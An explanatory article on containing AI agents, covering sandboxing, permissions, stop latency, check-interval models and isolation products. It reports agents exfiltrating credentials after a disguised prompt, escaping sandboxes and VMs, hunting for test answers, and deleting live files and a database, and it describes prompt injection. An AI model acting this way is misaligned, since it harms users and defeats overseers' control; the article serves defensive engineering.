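# Containing autonomous AI agents: limits on what they can do, and the conflict between speed and the ability to stop them

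## What containing an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it produces a final answer. Companies use agents to write and test software, answer customers, query databases and operate other programs, often with nobody watching each step. Agents need containment because they issue commands faster than people can read them. Containment is the engineering that limits what an agent can reach and change, whatever the model does. It includes isolating the machine that runs the agent's code, restricting the agent's network access and passwords, setting rules for its actions, checking those actions before they take effect, and being able to trace, stop and undo them.

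### One small task, step by step

The model in an agent only produces text, so something else has to carry out actions such as running a command or opening a file. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which is text in a prescribed format that names the action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) calls the program that runs the agent's loop the harness. The harness assembles the text that the model reads, performs the requested actions within the permissions that the user has granted, and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its programming agent Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

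Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a login module whose tests fail, then deploy the fix to the servers that customers use. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the repair. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model issues a tool call to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model requests two files and receives their contents. It then requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. Anthropic's example ends there, but deploying the fix takes one more tool call, a deployment command that the harness runs with a credential (a key or password) the company's servers accept.

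An engineer can place a limit at every stage of this.

| Point in the task | Limit that fits there |
|---|---|
| Before the loop starts | Leave unneeded tools off the list, withhold credentials, cap the number of passes and the spending |
| The model reads the request | Use training and standing instructions to make harmful tool calls less likely |
| The model requests a tool call | Have the harness compare the call with a set of rules, then run it, refuse it or ask a person |
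| The harness runs the command | Run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code can reach |
| The result comes back | Inspect the text before the model reads it |
| The deployment reaches the servers | Accept only a narrow credential, demand a second approval, keep the old version ready |
| The loop repeats | Let a person or a monitoring program interrupt it |

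None of these replaces the others. A rule that lets an agent run tests also lets it run whatever code the test files contain, so only the sandbox limits what that command can do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's programming agent Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides; tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own restrictions. Spending caps can also act late. Claude Code checks spending against its cap only after a model response arrives, so according to Anthropic the total can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever other agents started by the first one spend before they stop. When an action is refused, the model receives the refusal as one more result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

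### Probability and blast radius

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, whatever the cause. It can vary widely even when the model and its chance of a mistake stay the same. If the deployment credential in the example works only for the login service, the worst case is that nobody can log in, or that the wrong people can. If it is an administrator's key to every server, the worst case includes damage to the customer database and perhaps the backups.

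Each new permission increases the damage an agent could do, even as better training makes that damage less likely. Anthropic reports that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. It argues that the benefits of adopting agents now far outweigh the risks, provided that engineers can cap the damage.

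Government security agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, agrees with Anthropic that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. But it tells organisations never to grant broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deploying fixes to a live login service would not qualify. Anthropic sells agents and has experience running them, while the agencies write partly for operators of critical infrastructure, for whom even one bad failure may be unacceptable.

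### Supervising an agent or limiting it

Anthropic describes two broad ways to cap the damage an agent can do. One is to supervise the agent, with a person or a second model deciding whether to allow each action. The other is to limit what the agent is able to do, so that some actions fail no matter who wants them. Anthropic uses the word "containment" only for the second, but here it covers both, because engineers combine them in practice.

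Supervising an agent requires a correct judgement every time. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests were presumably harmless, but the falling attention is a weakness. The classifier that Anthropic built to take over many of these decisions misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond the agent's task.

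In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise tested only one prompt, so the result doesn't give a general rate. Judging the agent's intentions could not have helped, because the instruction came from the legitimate user and there was nothing odd for the model to detect. A sandbox without access to the credentials would have prevented all 24 leaks, as would an egress control (a restriction on the network traffic that may leave the sandbox) that blocked the address.

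Anthropic identifies three sources of risk. The first is user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as a developer telling the agent to skip the tests and deploy. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as deleting tests to make them pass. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. The third source is outside attackers, who work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses.

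Defences go in three places as well, though they do not pair off with the three risks:

- The environment is where sandboxes, file permissions and network restrictions belong. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.
- The model can have training, standing instructions and classifiers, all of which change what the agent tends to do. On a benchmark of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.
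- External content is everything that reaches the agent from sources its operator does not control, such as web pages and outside tools. Here engineers can inspect the text, or narrow the tool: an agent that can only read a database is safer to deploy widely than one that can also write to it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, takes the argument for environmental limits furthest. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and makes no assumption about whether the model is well behaved. A mechanism outside the model, called the reference monitor, permits or rejects each action under an explicit policy. One objection is that a capable enough agent will find flaws in the monitor or the sandbox. The paper concedes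 that boundaries built on large, general-purpose services are hard to get right, but it attributes the escapes so far to incomplete boundaries and does not take them as proof that containment must fail.

Even a perfect boundary does not constrain actions inside it. An agent with permission to deploy the login module, for example, can deploy a bad version of it.

### The confinement problem and the design principles

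Lampson (1973) described that last difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, though the customer at least has the faulty output as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

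Total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program, would solve the confinement problem. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because it would rule out even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can carry information out. A program can also leak information through the bill for its services, or by varying the load it places on the machine while another program watches. Lampson instead proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

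For the agent with the login module, this means that the test runner, the service that supplies software packages and the deployment service must each be trustworthy or have its own limits. This rule is easy to break. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 got past their network restrictions through a shared package service. Lampson also saw that closing the subtler channels may slow the program down, and that a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer only to cap its rate.

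Lampson dealt only with leaks, but Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also covered unauthorised changes to data and attacks that stop legitimate users from working. Because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, the paper offered eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them recur throughout agent engineering.

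Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access their current job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and the idea of blast radius comes directly from this principle. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless there is a reason to grant it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets an entry on a list of permitted actions, the program fails to do something it should, and someone soon complains. Forgetting an entry on a list of forbidden actions lets the program do something it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Designers of agent systems therefore prefer allowlists, which permit only the listed destinations or actions.

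Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same fault in a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can use the old "allow" decision to reach customers' accounts.

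### What is different about agents

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) presents its design as applying these principles unchanged to a new setting. The principles do carry over, but they are harder to apply there for two reasons.

An agent's permissions are hard to set because its actions can't be known in advance. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job depends on what the user types and often on what the agent finds along the way. Repairing the login module might take one edit, or it might require a new package, the server logs and a change to the database. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that the model "represents all possible programs at once", so it has no fixed function from which to work out the minimum privileges. Agents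 therefore typically get access to all their tools all the time. Another model could write a policy for each task, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that this model would be as unpredictable as the one it restricts. Turning a request in ordinary language into an enforceable policy, with some assurance that the two match, remains an open research problem.

The other reason is that text the agent reads can redirect it. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate, or a stranger might put a similar line in the documentation of a package that the bug-fixing agent opens. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with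 SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without separating the two, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Telling agents to ignore every instruction they read would not work either, since their job often requires following a manual or a package's set-up notes. David C advises designers to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and that in the worst case the attacker will have direct access to the agent's tools. He repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that reads strangers' emails would then have only the tools one would give a stranger. Applied strictly, the rule would also take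 away the bug-fixing agent's deployment credential as soon as it opened a stranger's documentation. This is safe but may prevent the agent from finishing the job.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) say the central challenge of this kind of design is finding the tightest sandbox that still lets an agent do its task. A firm boundary can save time because people don't have to approve each action inside it, but it also rules out some work. Anything that must cross the boundary still needs checking. These checks slow down an agent that may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, but removing them means a failure can go unnoticed for longer.

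## How speed and time to stop determine the damage

An agent that goes wrong carries on until it finishes, hits a limit or is stopped. The damage depends on how fast it acts, how much harm each action does and how long it takes to stop it. A simple model of these three factors can illustrate how defences compare, but operators rarely know its inputs with any precision.

Call the number of actions per second r and the harm per action h. The time to stop, T, runs from the first harmful action until no further action takes effect. B is the hard cap that the agent's access sets, in other words its blast radius. Then:

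damage ≤ min(B, r × h × T)

Suppose the agent from the login example starts corrupting customer accounts at 10 a second. Each account costs $2 to repair, and the company needs five minutes to stop the agent. The damage is 10 accounts a second × 300 seconds × $2, or $6,000. If the agent's credential reaches only 1,000 accounts, the damage stops at $2,000 after 100 seconds, even if nobody has noticed.

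Only B limits the damage when nobody notices the failure. A rate limit lowers r, but T keeps growing and the agent reaches the same total later. People often don't stop a harmful system. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that draws on the AI Incident Database, found a stop of some kind in 31.7% of 120 incidents involving autonomous agents, and in 17.6% of incidents involving systems that were not agents at all. Some of the incidents without a stop were presumably over before anyone could act, so the figures don't measure how often an attempted stop fails. But they do suggest that people will often not intervene when a plan relies on them to.

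### The four parts of the time to stop

T is the sum of four delays:

- Detecting: a person or a monitoring program has to notice that something is wrong.
- Deciding: someone has to judge whether the problem justifies a stop, and have the authority to order one.
- Delivering: the order has to reach every machine on which the agent is running.
- Finishing: actions already under way have to complete or fail. An engineer may halt the model while a script that it started earlier is still deleting files.

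Companies can easily overlook the time a stop order takes to arrive, because pressing the button feels like the last step. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives illustrative figures for a common design in which the off switch is a setting that the agent's software reads from a central service. Saving the new setting takes about 0.2 seconds, and copying it between regions takes one to three seconds. A cache may then supply the old value for up to a minute, and each server may check for the current value only once a minute. In the worst case, the order takes about two minutes to arrive. The post proposes a remedy that takes little effort, which is to time the switch in a regular drill and write the result next to the instruction to use it.

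Shortening one part of the delay helps only in proportion to its share of the total. If a company takes an hour to notice a failure, cutting delivery from two minutes to two seconds barely changes the damage. In the two cases below, the longest delays came from different parts.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The account below is the developer's own, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

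The developer had told the agent to repair copies of the project's files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent found the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led elsewhere on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

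The script deleted about 468 live files a second. If someone had noticed the first wrong deletion and taken 30 seconds to stop the script, it would still have deleted about 14,000 files. To keep the loss below 100 files, someone would have had to stop it within about 0.2 seconds, which is too fast for any person. Nobody intervened, and the agent told the developer "I broke something" only after the script had finished.

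The model behind the agent started a script that made tens of thousands of changes, so it did not have to generate output quickly to cause this. Counting tool calls would have given a badly wrong estimate of r. To foresee the damage, a person asked to approve the command would have had to read the script and know about the links.

Nothing stopped the script early, so the files it could reach determined the loss. A sandbox that confined deletions to the mirror would have protected the live project however fast the script ran. Antipov notes, however, that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an added Linux environment. With an up-to-date copy on another machine, each deletion would have done little harm, but the developer had none, and the script had also damaged the project's local version history.

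### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, ran out of control. The software contained no AI, but the case is unusually well documented and shows what people do while a fast system is doing harm. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

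In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server activated an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders, the system made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million on them, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

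Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30 and the first bad trade went through, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified the faulty component. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.

When trading opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one internal account. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. After noticing the problem, they seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do.

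Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the system before diagnosing the fault would have lost Knight some ordinary business, but it would have avoided losses of about $10 million a minute, at the average rate.

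Knight had not linked the account's $2 million limit to any automatic control. Its unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion by the end, so at an even pace they would have passed $2 million in roughly a second. A program that blocked new orders at that point would have prevented nearly all the loss, even if nobody understood the fault. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Exchanges can also halt trading, but a firm that relies on an exchange to do so can't control how long stopping takes.

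### What it costs to wait for people

Requiring a person to approve every step, the obvious response to these cases, makes an agent much slower. If a task takes 200 steps and the agent waits two minutes for approval at each one, it spends 6 hours and 40 minutes waiting, on top of the time for the work itself. The person also has to be available 200 times.

Reviewers also pay less attention as requests pile up, as Claude Code's users did, so each extra check adds less protection than the one before. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around agents, warns that time pressure can also make reviews worse.

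Limits on access can recover much of the lost time. Anthropic reports that permission requests in Claude Code fell by 84% after it introduced a sandbox where the agent could work largely without asking. If the same reduction applied to the 200-step task, 32 requests would remain and the waiting would fall to 64 minutes. Experienced users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more. They save time by watching for trouble instead of checking each step, though this relies on them noticing it.

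Good public figures for the overall gain from running agents unattended are hard to find. Anthropic says that giving Claude broad access makes its developers more productive, but does not say by how much. Anthropic does not always accept the risk, and in April 2026 it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for release.

Some checking saves time even when no lasting harm is at stake, because an agent that makes an early mistake may have to redo everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both checking only at the end and checking at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model. The intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The simulated agent made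 mistakes copied from real failures. A more reliable agent would have less work to redo, so fewer checks would be best.

Defenders of computer networks have another reason to avoid delay. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) grades agents on how well they clean up after something has gone wrong, and marks them down for running several diagnostic tools before cutting a malicious connection, because ransomware and data theft can escalate within seconds or minutes. A defensive agent that waits two minutes for approval gives the attacker two more minutes to do damage. Since a company can usually restore a connection more easily than it can recover stolen data, there is a good case for letting the agent cut connections on its own while a person still approves less reversible steps.

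### How often to check

The best interval between checks lies somewhere between checking every action and checking none. If someone checks the agent after every k actions and each check takes time c, checking adds an average of c/k to the time per action.

Suppose also that each action has a small probability λ of starting a failure, and that every later action does harm h until the next check finds it. A failure is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks, so on average it continues for about k/2 actions. The expected harm is λhk/2 per action, and the total cost per action is:

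c/k + λhk/2

Checking less often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that −c/k² + λh/2 = 0. Solving for k gives the best interval:

k* = √(2c/(λh))

If a check costs $1, one action in 10,000 starts a failure, and each action from then until the next check does $5 of harm, then the best interval between checks is k* = √4,000, or about 63 actions.

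| Actions between checks | Checking, cents per action | Expected harm, cents per action | Total, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 | 100.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| 63 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

A rough estimate of the best interval is good enough, since doubling or halving the interval raises the total by only about 25%. Because of the square root, the interval should change more slowly than the agent's reliability does. For example, an agent that fails a quarter as often needs half as many checks.

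The interval between checks affects only the detection part of the time to stop. If the agent takes another 100 actions after every discovery, during the deciding, delivering and finishing parts, the expected harm rises by 100λh per action, here 5 cents, whatever the interval. At 63 actions between checks, that added harm would exceed the cost of the checks and the undetected harm combined. A company in this position would do better to respond faster than to check more often.

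The formula resembles an older one in computing. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young worked out how often a long computing job should save its progress. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash. Young's answer was an interval of √(2 × time per save × average time between failures). For a computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, this gave 21 minutes.

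Young assumed that someone notices a crash at once. An agent's mistake may stay hidden until a check, so the problem is closer to inspecting a machine whose faults can't be seen from outside. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes a model of this kind by Barlow and colleagues, which assigns costs to inspections and to the time a fault goes unnoticed. For a constant failure rate, Kaio and Osaki's approximate solution reduces to the same square root as the formula for agents.

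### Where the model breaks

Agents' errors tend to cluster, whereas the formula assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. A mistaken belief stays in the text that the model reads and leads to further mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of coding agents and on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In both, statistical models predicted later errors better when they took earlier ones into account. The analysis was exploratory, and the coding-agent part had only 52 errors to predict, but the practical advice to check more closely after an error and less closely after a clean run is plausible. Young noticed the same clustering in 1974 and explained that "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't".

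The failure rate can also be far higher than one in 10,000. In the benchmark that Yan and colleagues used, 270 of 9,017 decisions were failures, or about 3%. Using that rate in the formula, with the other numbers unchanged, cuts the interval from 63 actions to about four. Many of those failures may do no continuing harm, which would make the interval longer.

Checks can also miss failures. If each check misses an existing failure with probability b, then in Kaio and Osaki's analysis the best interval between checks shrinks to √((1−b)/(1+b)) times its length with perfect checks. If checks miss half of existing failures, the best interval falls from 63 actions to about 36. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the failure. A reviewer who doesn't understand a script will probably not understand it the next time either, in which case checking more often adds work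 without finding the failure.

Harm may grow faster than the number of actions, for example when one bad file corrupts others. If the damage after m further actions is m² dollars instead of 5m, the same reasoning leads to a cube root, and the best interval falls from 63 actions to about 25. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what share of actions should go unreviewed. In its model, each unreviewed action does more harm as that share rises, because errors feed into other unreviewed actions. The best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and 8% when the harm is 80% of that cost. Above 100%, the paper recommends reviewing everything. Without the compounding, the best policy would always be to review either everything or nothing.

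A single irreversible action can do all the damage. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent used one request to the hosting provider to delete the main database of PocketOS, a software company, along with the backups stored there. The whole episode took nine seconds. Checking after every action would have been too late. Only a check before the request, or a credential that could not delete the backups, would have prevented the loss.

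## Isolating the machine on which the agent's code runs

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The methods of isolating an agent's code differ mainly in which software handles these calls and in what an attacker gains from a flaw in that software.

In the login example, the agent runs the project's tests. Suppose an attacker has planted code in one test file to read the developer's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without isolation, the kernel of the developer's computer (the host) checks only whether the user who started the program may read the file. The developer started the agent and owns the key, so the kernel lets the planted code read it.

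### Four kinds of isolation

The lightest method runs the program on the host's kernel and restricts what it can do. On macOS, the Seatbelt feature checks the program's requests against a policy. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool starts the program with a restricted view of the disk, and a kernel feature called seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. Any programs that this program starts inherit the same limits, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, so the planted code can't escape them by launching another one.

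*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that enforces its rules in three ways. Landlock, a kernel feature, enforces rules that the developer knows in advance, such as which folders a program may read. Seccomp, another kernel feature, blocks other dangerous system calls. Some decisions depend on details known only when the program makes a call, such as the address it is trying to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the program and passes the call to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't swap in another address after the check.

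All of this relies on the host's kernel. A kernel flaw could give the planted code control of the whole machine, and Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from what Sandlock protects against. The rules can also be too loose. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, so the planted code could read the SSH key unless someone adds a rule against it. It could not easily send the key anywhere, because the sandbox blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs restrictions on both files and network access, since code that can change any file could also regain network access.

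A container goes further by giving a program its own set of files and its own view of running processes and the network. The developer's home folder isn't in the container, so the planted code finds no key. But the container's system calls still go to the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug affecting one container affects every container on that host.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry. It handles most system calls itself and can make only a limited range of calls to the host, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still has little of the host's kernel to attack. The extra step slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes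 sequential file reads about 20–40% slower. The model itself takes 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice.

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel on hardware simulated by a program called the virtual machine monitor. The planted code's request goes to the VM's kernel, which has no access to the host's disk. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls the VM, but needs another flaw, in the monitor, to reach the host. A micro-VM is a VM with most of the simulated devices removed, so it starts faster and has fewer places for flaws. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in Firecracker micro-VMs.

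The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Docker, the best-known container software, and their own sandbox, which starts in about 6 milliseconds, so the other figures are rough.

| Isolation | What handles system calls | What a flaw there exposes | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (bubblewrap) | The host's kernel, after checking the rules | The host | 30 ms |
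| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The host's kernel | The host and its other containers | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The Sentry | The Sentry, which can make few calls to the host | 200 ms |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | The VM's own kernel | The VM, with the monitor still protecting the host | 100 ms |

### How five products compared

The kind of isolation a product uses only partly indicates how well it protects the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products with their default settings on one Linux server. They ran 28 checks of whether code in the sandbox could read identifying details of the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers. They also counted how many of 14 system features that past attacks have exploited were still reachable from inside, though a reachable feature doesn't mean that an attack would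 work.

| Product | Isolation | Host details exposed, of 28 | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Updates to the isolation software, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Micro-VM (Firecracker) | 0 | 7 | None for 399 days, if self-hosted |
| Microsandbox | Micro-VM (libkrun) | 0 | 11 | Every 1–3 months |
| Arrakis | Micro-VM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 | 12 | None for over 471 days |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 5 | Current |
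| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 | Current |

The container exposed the most about its host, as expected, because it shares the host's kernel. But it did no worse than two of the three micro-VMs on reachable features. Daytona runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections, so a container with those protections on might do better.

Published vulnerabilities favour the stronger kinds of isolation, though less than they used to. In the two years to May 2026, runc, the software that starts Daytona's containers, had four vulnerabilities, all of which could help code escape to the host. gVisor had three, none of which could. Firecracker had two that could help code escape and Cloud Hypervisor had one, all published in 2026. Over the same period the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities. Many would not help an attacker in a sandbox,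 but a container leaves the host open to any that an ordinary program can trigger.

Libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count that in its favour. They found no sign that its developers use fuzzing (feeding software malformed input to find bugs), so perhaps nobody has looked hard for vulnerabilities. Of the five products' engines, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results.

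Slow updates can cancel out the advantage of a strong design. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. Arrakis kept installing an old version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer versions came out, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities. Anyone choosing between these products needs to know who installs the updates as well as what kind of boundary each one uses.

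Even an up-to-date VM may not contain the most capable models. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf VM often enough to remove "all doubt". The tester blames the amount of software an attacker can reach from inside an ordinary VM, which includes even display support. This supports using stripped-down micro-VMs, although it doesn't show that they would have contained the model.

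### What isolation costs in time and effort

The boundary adds little time. If an agent runs 200 commands and starts a new sandbox for each, the start-up times above total 6 seconds with bubblewrap, 20 with Firecracker, 40 with gVisor and 60 with Docker. A person would need hours to approve the commands one by one.

Most of the delay comes from filling the sandbox with what the code needs. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored on the machine beforehand. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages and 2.1 seconds to start the container and load them. In complete coding tasks, *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that setting up the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, about as much as the model's processing.

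One remedy is a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the packages already loaded. When Sivaraman and colleagues restored a snapshot with a single package, the sandbox was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds. Larger snapshots take longer, and their measurements fit a simple formula:

start-up time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × (snapshot size in MB) + time to load any missing packages

Adding a package of m megabytes delays every start by 0.0031m seconds. If a share p of scripts need the package and loading it separately takes t seconds, including it saves time on average when:

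p × t > 0.0031 × m

A 50 MB package that takes two seconds to load is therefore worth including in a snapshot if more than about 8% of scripts use it. Choosing packages in advance is difficult because an agent decides what it needs as it works. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Their system keeps several small snapshots and picks the best match for each script. It starts up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods that use the same amount of storage.

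For individual developers, the effort of using a sandbox may matter more than the seconds it adds. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox. Most respondents were engineers and a third worked in security, so the share among all users may well be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about getting network connections to work and setting up their tools again. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it.

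Coding agent developers haven't settled on a standard either. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, judges Codex's sandbox the most serious. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, while Hermes has no operating-system isolation of its own and leaves containment to whatever environment the user connects. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found five other agents that rely mainly on Docker.

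### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products. It chose each kind partly based on whether the product's typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

When a user chats with Claude on claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user has nothing to approve, and the code can't reach the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers' data apart. The drawback is that the agent can't access the user's own files, and the container's files last only for the session.

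Claude Code needs access to a developer's files because it works on their projects. It launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this reasonable because developers can read commands and already install software from strangers several times a week. When users became less attentive to these requests, Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. The built-in file tools, and any external tools the user connects, still run directly on the host. A developer who wants to confine those too has to run all of Claude Code in a container or VM.

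Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may never have used a command line. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes temporary files. Someone who can't read the command can't tell whether it will delete anything else, so asking for approval protects them very little. Because the boundary has to hold without the user's judgement, Anthropic put Cowork in a full VM with access only to the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's own settings. The user's credentials stay on the host.

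This reasoning depends too much on trusting developers. In the February 2026 exercise, even an Anthropic employee fell for a malicious prompt. The best argument for the lighter sandbox is convenience. Developers need their own tools, local databases and network connections, and the complaints in Prasakis's survey suggest that many would avoid a sandbox that interfered with their work.

### Running the agent loop inside or outside the virtual machine

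An engineer also has to decide where to run the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. In Cowork's first version, the entire agent ran inside the VM. This had a security advantage because no program outside the VM could grant an exception to the isolation. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether to apply it to each command, and a clever prompt injection or a careless approval can cause that program to run a command unsandboxed.

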